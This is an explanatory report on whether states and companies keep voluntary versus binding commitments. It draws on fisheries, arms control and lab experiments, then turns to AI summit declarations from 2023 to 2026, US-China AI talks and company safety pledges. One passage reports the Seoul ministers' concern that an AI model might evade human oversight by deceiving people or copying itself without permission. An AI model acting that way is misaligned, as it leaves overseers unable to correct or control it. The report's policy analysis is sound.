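Downs and colleagues illustrated their argument with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each country can gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In their example, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even a threat never to cooperate again deters cheating only on cuts of up to about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the general point is that deeper agreements need larger penalties.

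### Evidence that could separate them

Both sides expect high compliance with undemanding agreements. They disagree about demanding agreements that carry no penalties. If Chayes and Chayes are right, such agreements should be common, and states with the means to keep them should usually do so. Downs and colleagues expect states to avoid or break them.

Downs and colleagues found few deep agreements among American arms control deals. A 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add missiles on submarines, and its 1979 successor allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The main exceptions came at the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers agreed, without strong enforcement, to a 40% cut in the strategic warheads covered by one treaty. Downs and colleagues discounted these cuts because the Soviet political system was disappearing anyway.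 This is reasonable, but it excludes the best evidence against their argument.

The history of trade rules fits the prediction by Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments come with stronger enforcement. For decades, a country could block a ruling against it under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic, though they may have wanted both for some other reason.

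They also looked at why states break agreements. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, which is hard to explain by a lack of means. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, but the United States justified the extra weight with a clause on protection against air and submarine attack. The battleship *Yamato*, their most dramatic example, is weak evidence because Japan had left the treaty before it began building the ship.

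Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and crews discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner complied. Inspectors can check for the tanks in port, but most discharges at sea go unseen. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so the case cannot show which change mattered more.

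The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, on air pollution in Europe, is a more direct test of the managerial explanations. Its meaning was clear and undisputed, and the parties had enough time to carry it out. Statistical tests found no sign that countries with greater political capacity complied better. But most parties were fairly rich and well organised, so a lack of means was unlikely to be their main problem.

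### Studies of many agreements

Chayes and Chayes wrote that whaling countries had complied fully with their quotas while whale numbers crashed, because the quotas were too high. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, questioned even this compliance, because evidence had emerged that the Soviet Union falsified its catch data. He also pointed out that former Soviet states met the terms of many environmental treaties simply because their economies had collapsed.

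David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff therefore looked beyond compliance in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998). Their project traced 14 cases to see how commitments had changed what governments and companies did. In some, non-binding promises were more ambitious than binding ones and had more influence. A government that doubts it can meet a target will be reluctant to make it a legal duty but may still promise to try.

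The non-binding commitment on nitrogen oxides, a cause of acid rain, was more ambitious than the binding one. In 1988 European and North American governments signed a binding protocol that generally required them only to hold emissions at 1987 levels. Twelve countries also declared, without binding themselves, that they would cut emissions by about 30% by 1998. According to *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997), a commentary from the same project, Norway joined the declaration under pressure from its Nordic neighbours. It later missed the target.

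A non-binding text can also require different things of different countries. In 1987 the North Sea states promised to halve the nutrients and toxic substances they released into the sea, but the nutrient target covered only ecologically sensitive areas. Norway's parliament declared the country's whole coastline sensitive, while Britain said its North Sea coast had no such areas. The same promise therefore cost Norway much more than it cost Britain. This flexibility let reluctant states stay in the agreement while others went further.

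The commentary suggests that domestic pressure is probably the most important influence in most cases. It also stresses regular review of each country's actions. These reviews often depended on industry and campaign groups because the official bodies were weak. But the commentary acknowledges that such cases can prove little. For example, under one voluntary system, exporters of hazardous pesticides needed the importing government's consent, but poor data made it hard to tell whether the system worked.

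In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young (2011) compared two databases, one covering 23 regimes and the other 14. A regime here means the whole set of rules, bodies and practices around a problem. They concluded that regimes make a difference, and that results depend on factors such as the distribution of power, the balance of eager and reluctant states, and how well people understand the problem. The data are largely expert judgements, including on what would have happened without the regime.

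Other voluntary agreements seem to have had little effect. In its code on recruiting health workers, the World Health Organization asks rich countries not to recruit from countries that are short of staff. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries four years after governments adopted the code. Most interviewees said it had not directly led to any significant change in policy or regulation. Most had also said this after 11 months.

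Steven Hoffman led the largest review of treaties, published in 2022. By his account for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They based their main statistical analysis on the 82 stronger studies. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that showed potential to improve results. The team probably planned this comparison in advance, because *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the review's protocol, had already listed it.

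This favours Downs and colleagues, but the review covered only treaties whose effects someone had measured. Trade agreements also differ from other treaties in more than their penalties. A country that opens its market often benefits even if its partners are slow to follow, whereas a country that stops overfishing alone may just leave more fish for others.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

Governments decide whether to make an agreement binding based partly on how hard the problem is. Suppose that making an agreement binding always raised compliance by 10 percentage points.

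| Form | Compliance on easy problems | Compliance on hard problems | Agreements | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding | 80% | 30% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 70% |
| Binding | 90% | 40% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 50% |

The non-binding agreements have a much better average, although each would have done better as a treaty. The bias can also make treaties look better than they are. With nitrogen oxides, for example, governments put the easier target in the treaty and the harder one in the declaration.

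A similar problem arises from which states join a treaty. As Raustiala observed, most states that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were not trying to build nuclear weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. Comparing the same parties and limits before and after a change in legal form helps, as with the southern bluefin quotas in 1994, but such cases are rare.

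### How voluntary rules become law

Voluntary rules often become law later, through a treaty or national legislation. FAO's voluntary model for port inspections led to a treaty, and governments turned the rules on consent to pesticide imports into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998. Japan wrote its eel cap into farm licences, and the United States gave satellite operators a stricter deadline than the guidelines set.

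Governments tend to make the parts of a commitment binding when they are easier to check, as with the 1963 test ban, or fall mainly on outsiders, as with port inspections. The rules that remain voluntary may therefore look ineffective partly because governments have already made the easier ones law.

National law matters because companies, crews and farmers carry out most of the activity that these agreements are meant to limit. A government can fine an eel farmer under a licensing law, but not under a joint statement with other governments. The 1997 commentary noted that no comparative studies had tested the common assumption that treaties pass into national law more readily than voluntary texts. It also argued that some policies, such as tradable pollution permits, probably need binding limits, since a permit's value is uncertain if governments can ignore the limit.

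### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers choose the rules, which removes much of the selection problem. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner gave groups of eight people a shared resource that they could overuse. In the main version, each player had 25 tokens per round. A token invested privately earned 5 units. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared pool, the pool paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² units, divided among the players in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

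The group does best when one more token in the pool adds only as much as it would earn privately:

23 − 0.5*X* = 5, so *X* = 36

At that point a player who adds a token to the pool still gains about 13 units, because most of the damage falls on the other seven. If all eight follow their own interest, they put in 64 tokens and collect only 40% of the pool's largest possible gain.

| Rules | Share of largest gain | Share after fees and fines |
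|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, after which the group chose to use fines | 93% | 90% |

Discussion raised players' gains considerably, even though nobody enforced what they said. Fines without discussion did little good, because players spent much of their gain on the fees they had to pay to fine each other. Fines worked best when players had first agreed on a rule to enforce.

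The last row has its own selection problem, because groups that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. The players also had identical resources, so equal shares were an obvious solution. The governments that fish for mackerel also talk every year, but they have no obvious way to divide the catch.

### Promises when the danger point is unknown

Overuse sometimes becomes disastrous only beyond a certain point, such as the size below which a fish stock collapses. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether groups avoid such a point when they know where it is. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before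 buying, players proposed a group target and made individual pledges, neither of which was binding.

Suppose the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A player who does the same spends €6, gets €0.75 back from those chips and avoids a €15 loss. Keeping the promise is therefore in the player's own interest.

In another version, the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with equal probability. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the usual €0.05, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the ten players together gain €2. Each player therefore does better by leaving the buying to others, even though the group would gain if everyone bought more.

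| What players knew | Average group pledge | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger point and size of loss | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Danger point only | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that did not know the danger point pledged slightly more than the others but bought only about half of what they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When players knew both the danger point and the size of the loss, two groups failed, each because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

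Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups could still cooperate successfully under uncertainty if the range of possible danger points was narrow enough, but that behaviour changed sharply once the range widened past a certain limit. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises the later experiments, reports that even an uncertain danger point leads to more cooperation than no danger point.

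Barrett and Dannenberg named fish quotas and space debris as problems of this kind. If they are right, better stock surveys could improve both scientific advice and compliance. But the governments in the mackerel dispute mostly accept the science and still overfish, so knowing the danger point with more certainty would not settle their disagreement over shares.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, found that review was more likely to change targets and pledges than contributions. Where contributions rose, the effect was fairly small, although governments often hope that publicly reviewing one another's promises will encourage everyone to do more. Other experiments have found larger benefits, perhaps because players willing to cooperate can use pledges to test, without risk, whether others are too.

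A threat to restrict trade may also fail. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, linking trade to a shared goal sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how the gains from trade compared with the gains from the shared goal.

### How far students can stand for states

The students in Magdeburg played for small sums and answered only to themselves, whereas a fisheries minister answers to boat owners and voters and may leave office before a stock recovers. States also differ greatly in size and wealth, while the players were equal. The students saw exactly what everyone else had contributed, but governments trying to limit tuna or eel catches often can't see exactly what other governments have done.

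Experienced officials may also bargain differently from students. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) tested 102 officials and executives with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. In the game they played, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The officials and executives rejected low offers more often than students did. If governments behave the same way, they may refuse an unequal division of a fish stock even when having no agreement leaves them worse off.

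Experiments are therefore better evidence of how a particular rule changes behaviour than of how often states will comply. The experiment shows that people sometimes keep promises without a penalty, but it gives no reason to expect that repeated talks would get governments 73% of the possible gain from a fishery.

### When being first wins a prize

A state that breaks a fishing limit gains some extra fish but has to face the others again next season, whereas the winner of a technology race may take most of the prize and end the contest, making later retaliation useless. In the ten-state fishing game, a government keeps the limit if it values next season at at least about 0.56 of this one. Suppose it values next season at 0.6, but each season there is a 10% chance that somebody wins the race and ends the game. Next season is then worth only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the government breaks the limit,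 even before counting any prize for winning.

*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), added a prize for finishing first. It models teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, so *e* measures how much a team cares about being first.

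Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by 0.3, and suppose both promise full safety. If the trailing team keeps its promise, it loses and gets 1 − *e*. If it cuts its safety to just under 0.7, it wins and can expect about 0.7. Its gain from breaking the promise is therefore:

0.7 − (1 − *e*) = *e* − 0.3

In general, the gain is the value of being first minus the size of the lead.

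The leader can anticipate this and cut its own safety level, *s*, to stay ahead. The trailing team must then cut its safety level below *s* − 0.3 to overtake the leader. This is worth doing only if *s* − 0.3 is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, meaning *s* is more than 0.3/*e*. The leader therefore chooses 0.3/*e*, or full safety if 0.3/*e* is 1 or more.

| Value of being first (*e*) | Trailing team's result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks it | Gain from breaking it | Leader's safety level without enforcement | Chance of disaster |
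|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |

A penalty would have to exceed the gain from breaking the promise and take effect before the race ended. A smaller lead makes the race more dangerous because the trailing team needs to sacrifice less safety to win.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Knowing how advanced a rival is differs from knowing whether it has kept a safety promise, and the model has no inspectors or penalties, so this finding does not contradict the fisheries cases, where better information helps states keep limits. The model also assumes that there is only one winner and that safety work brings no advantage in the race. If the runner-up can still sell a useful product, *e* is lower and so is the temptation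 to cut safety.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the voluntary commitments in fisheries, in orbit and between rival powers. "Not needed" means the rule was the same for everyone, so there was nothing to divide.

| Commitment | Can others see a breach? | Cost of restraint | Agreed shares? | Penalties | Parties | Domestic law | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin quotas to 1994 | Poorly | Low for Japan until 1989, then high | Yes | Possible loss of access to fishing waters | 3 | Binding quotas in Australia | Reported catches mostly within limits; large hidden catches likely |
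| Mackerel since 2010 | Yes | High | No | Lost eco-label; port closures aimed at Russia | 7 | Each party sets its own quota | Catches well above scientific advice |
| FAO code | Partly | High for fleet cuts | Not needed | None | All states | Uneven | No country scored "good" |
| Driftnet moratorium | Yes | Moderate; other gear available | Not needed | US trade sanctions | All UN members, but few large fleets | US law provided the sanctions | Most large fleets stopped |
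| Japanese eel cap | Poorly | Low, except when eels are abundant | Yes | None between members | 4 | Fines in Japan and Taiwan | Ten seasons within the cap, then a clear breach |
| Space debris guidelines | Mostly | Varies with orbit | Not needed | Licence refusal in some countries | 13 agencies, many operators | Licence rules in several countries | Improving, but poor for many large satellites |
| Anti-satellite test pledge | Yes | Low | Not needed | None | 38 | Little needed | No known breach |
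| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | Yes in the air, poorly underground | High | Not needed | Others could resume tests | 3 | Little needed | Lasted 34 months |
| Cyber-theft pledge, 2015 | Poorly | Low for the US; high for China if it was stealing secrets | Not needed | Threat of sanctions; criminal charges | 2 | US criminal law | US alleged a breach; China denied it |

Nine cases are too few to separate six influences, particularly when several occur together. For example, compliance with the anti-satellite pledge is visible and requires little sacrifice, so its clean record could be due to either. The nuclear test pause shows that visibility is not enough when restraint requires a large sacrifice, and the mackerel case shows that it is not enough when parties dispute their shares. Having few parties did not guarantee success either, since the cyber pledge had only two and still did not succeed.

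Comparing members of a single agreement can be more informative, because they may face the same kind of limit in the same season but different national penalties, as eel farmers in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea did in 2024–25.

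## AI declarations between governments since 2023

Each of the nine commitments compared so far asked governments to do or stop doing something. Since 2023 governments have signed a series of declarations on frontier AI, but most sentences in them express concern or hope, such as "AI could cause catastrophic harm", and contain no promise that a government could break. If governments promised instead that "each government will publish its limits on AI risk by 10 February", anyone could check on 11 February which had done so. The declarations contain few promises of that kind, and most of those concern meetings and reports.

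### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023), held at Bletchley Park in England that November. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their undertakings were much looser than their warnings. They resolved to intensify their cooperation, support an international network of safety research and build "risk-based policies", which could differ "based on national circumstances". A government could therefore cite its circumstances to justify passing no law. The governments also looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did.

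The UK, which hosted the summit, called the declaration a "landmark agreement" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). That is a fair description of who signed it, since the signatories included the United States, the UK and China, but not of the duties they accepted.

At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", and AI companies made safety pledges. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its list of countries adds Mexico and New Zealand but does not include Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text.

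The ministers named two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This was the closest governments came to a dated promise on AI risk at any of the summits.

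This wording is weaker than the commitment to develop shared thresholds described in Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Governments planned to collaborate, with the ambition of developing proposals that others would only consider. A government could claim to have done its part by sending an official to one workshop. The statement from the French summit, which governments had chosen as their deadline, contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Governments may have exchanged proposals in private, but they adopted none at the summit.

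The statement from the February 2025 summit in Paris (AI Action Summit, 2025) has six priorities. The first is wider access to AI, and others cover innovation, jobs and the environment. The signatories praised the two earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risk they named as such was to "information integrity", which they promised to keep addressing. At first 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries.

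China signed the statement at the Paris summit, but the United States and the UK refused (Business Standard, 2025). JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The EU was unusually explicit about the legal status of the Paris text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the European Commission told member states in November 2024 that the text would be a "non-binding instrument". National officials still discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025 before their governments approved it.

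A year later, at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, the United States and the UK again endorsed a summit declaration, as did China and Russia. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. The total soon reached 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

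The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". In most sections, the endorsers only "take note of" an initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI. Governments do this by signing, so these sections leave them no commitments to keep afterwards. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called the meeting a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

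| Text | Signatories at first | US | UK | China | Closest to a promise about frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooperate to identify risks and act "as appropriate" |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | Develop proposals on risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Keep addressing risks to information integrity |
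| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries, 2 organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Downs and colleagues argued that states sign agreements that require little of them, which fits the fact that the text that requires the least has the most signatories. But the Paris statement doesn't fit their argument so well. It would have required almost nothing of the United States or Britain, so the burden of compliance can't explain why they didn't sign. Governments evidently attach some importance to signing even a text without duties, perhaps because others can quote it back at them.

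### What outlasted the summits

The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. That version came out in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

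The report has come out on schedule, but there is less evidence that governments use it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it, although each followed a new edition within weeks. Officials may still rely on it in domestic policy. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, whereas ICES advises governments on a maximum mackerel catch in tonnes, so everyone can see when they exceed it.

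The network of state AI institutes has done more practical work. The United States announced its institute at Bletchley, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023), and Britain set one up at the same time. In a separate statement at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), ten countries and the EU supported cooperation on the science of AI safety. South Korea also pledged to create an institute, and KEI, a Washington institute on Korean affairs, noted plans for a meeting in San Francisco later that year.

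The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China was not a founding member. The institutes have since run joint tests, including tests of how models behave in different languages and of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Ministers in Seoul had promised to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines only "as appropriate", so the institutes arguably did more than their governments had promised. The American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network did the same that December.

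In Paris the signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. They are to summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue, a meeting of governments and other participants, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

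This is the clearest case of governments keeping a promise from a summit text, since it is easy to verify that a UN body exists. Keeping it took very little new effort, because the same governments had already accepted both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN text of September 2024.

The G7 instead addressed companies. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, its leaders endorsed a voluntary code with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. For example, developers should look for risks before and after releasing a model, report publicly on its abilities and limits, and protect it from theft. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, named after the city where the G7 had met that May.

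In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies apply the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers under its name and asks for updates every year. This gives outsiders more information than FAO's anonymised summaries of its fisheries questionnaires.

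But no inspector verifies the answers against what a company does. If a developer writes that it tests its models for biological risks, a reader can't tell how thorough the tests were. Reporting is also voluntary, so a company that never fills in the form hasn't broken a promise.

### The American and Chinese accounts

The United States and China held one official meeting on AI in 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, they agreed to hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). China's commerce ministry said in September that the first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

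After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American list, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange "will occur by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an exchange "in November 2026". An exchange in October would have met only the American version of the commitment.

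The two governments also disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The two lists are nearly identical in substance. The governments will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Until the governments settle this, neither can show that the other broke the agreement by failing to report an incident. The 1963 test ban treaty, which set a fixed notice period for withdrawal, was much easier to apply in this respect.

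The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech that the United States and China were establishing it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The next step was to be Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

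Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The Korea Times had interpreted the American text as referring to the leaders' meeting, in which case the promised exchange took place on time. If the governments instead meant a working session between officials, with an agenda and technical staff, neither appears to have announced one by late November.

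Bessent described a further result to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope in at least two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, because a person had ordered the operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks, so there is no text to show which version was agreed.

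The United States and China kept competing in the meantime. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

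### Could anyone recognise a breach?

Saying that governments have complied with these texts is informative only where they could have failed to comply. The table applies this test to the main commitments.

| Undertaking | What would count as a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: build risk-based policies | Nothing clear, because each government decides what is appropriate | Cannot be judged |
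| Bletchley: meet again in 2024 | No meeting | Met in Seoul |
| Seoul: develop proposals on thresholds before Paris | No proposals by February 2025, though governments could claim private ones | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Seoul: share testing methods "as appropriate" | An end to all cooperation between institutes | Joint tests since 2024 |
| Paris: start the UN panel and Dialogue | No such bodies | Both set up in 2025 |
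| New Delhi: take note of voluntary initiatives | Nothing | Nothing to keep |
| G7 code | A company's false answer, which outsiders would struggle to detect | 20 organisations reported in the first round |
| US and China: exchange views in November | No exchange that month | Leaders discussed AI; no working session confirmed |
| US and China: set up an incident channel | No channel; silence after an incident is harder to judge | Still being set up in November |
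| US and China: keep humans in military decisions | Hard to define and almost impossible to observe | No written text |

Governments did well on their undertakings to hold meetings and create bodies, which are the easiest for outsiders to check. These required little of them, just as a catch limit requires little of fleets when it is set above what they can land. The one undertaking that governments seem to have dropped, the Seoul plan on thresholds, could have led to limits on the models themselves.

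Defenders of the declarations can reply that they were never meant to set limits. A government has to be able to measure something before it can restrain it, and before 2023 hardly any had staff who could test a frontier model. Within about a year of Bletchley, a network for this work had ten members. Other voluntary texts, including FAO's fisheries code and the space debris guidelines, also started with general principles, and governments later made parts of them binding.

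Better knowledge could also make restraint easier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups found it easier to hold back when they knew where the danger point was. If the same is true of governments and AI, a shared scientific report and common tests may be more useful than an early limit that no one knows how to set.

Critics can answer that none of these texts affects how fast companies develop AI. They contain no cap on training compute, no condition for releasing a model and no duty on governments to stop a company that takes excessive risks. More knowledge helps if governments fail to impose limits only because they are unsure of the danger. It helps much less if they want to be the first to develop advanced AI, just as good stock estimates have not stopped mackerel fleets from overfishing.

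American officials' statements in 2026 support the critics, though not consistently. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The November chip rules, which were meant to protect that lead, may slow Chinese developers but do not limit American ones. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules.

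## Voluntary commitments by AI companies to governments

Private companies build most frontier AI models, and governments have asked them for specific promises that summit declarations leave out. Sixteen companies made promises to the White House under President Biden, 20 to the British and South Korean governments, and six to President Trump. A company can make such a promise without waiting for a parliament to act, and the promise can apply in every country where the company operates.

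A state that accepts a catch limit can order its whole fleet to obey, while a company controls only its own work and can lose customers to a rival that promised nothing. But a government has more power over a company than over another state. If the company breaks its commitment, the government can pass a law, open an investigation or cancel a contract. A company that misleads customers or investors about its safety work may also break existing law, even if the commitment itself was not binding.

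In one of the first such commitments, four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The White House commitments of 2023

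In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted eight commitments that the White House had drawn up. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks and to label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

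*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, looking for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

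OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple met four, or 13%. The average was 53%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The commitments were written with frontier developers in mind, and several of the other signatories mainly use or adapt models built by others, so the gap does not show that membership improved the members' conduct.

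Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study puts the average for this commitment at 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

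The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half the companies made no models that generate either, so they had nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. A company that carries out all 30 practices but publishes evidence of only 15 scores 50%, the same as a company that carries out only 15 and publishes evidence of them all. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe security measures in detail.

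The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations and the commitment's text did not specify what protecting children required. However, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

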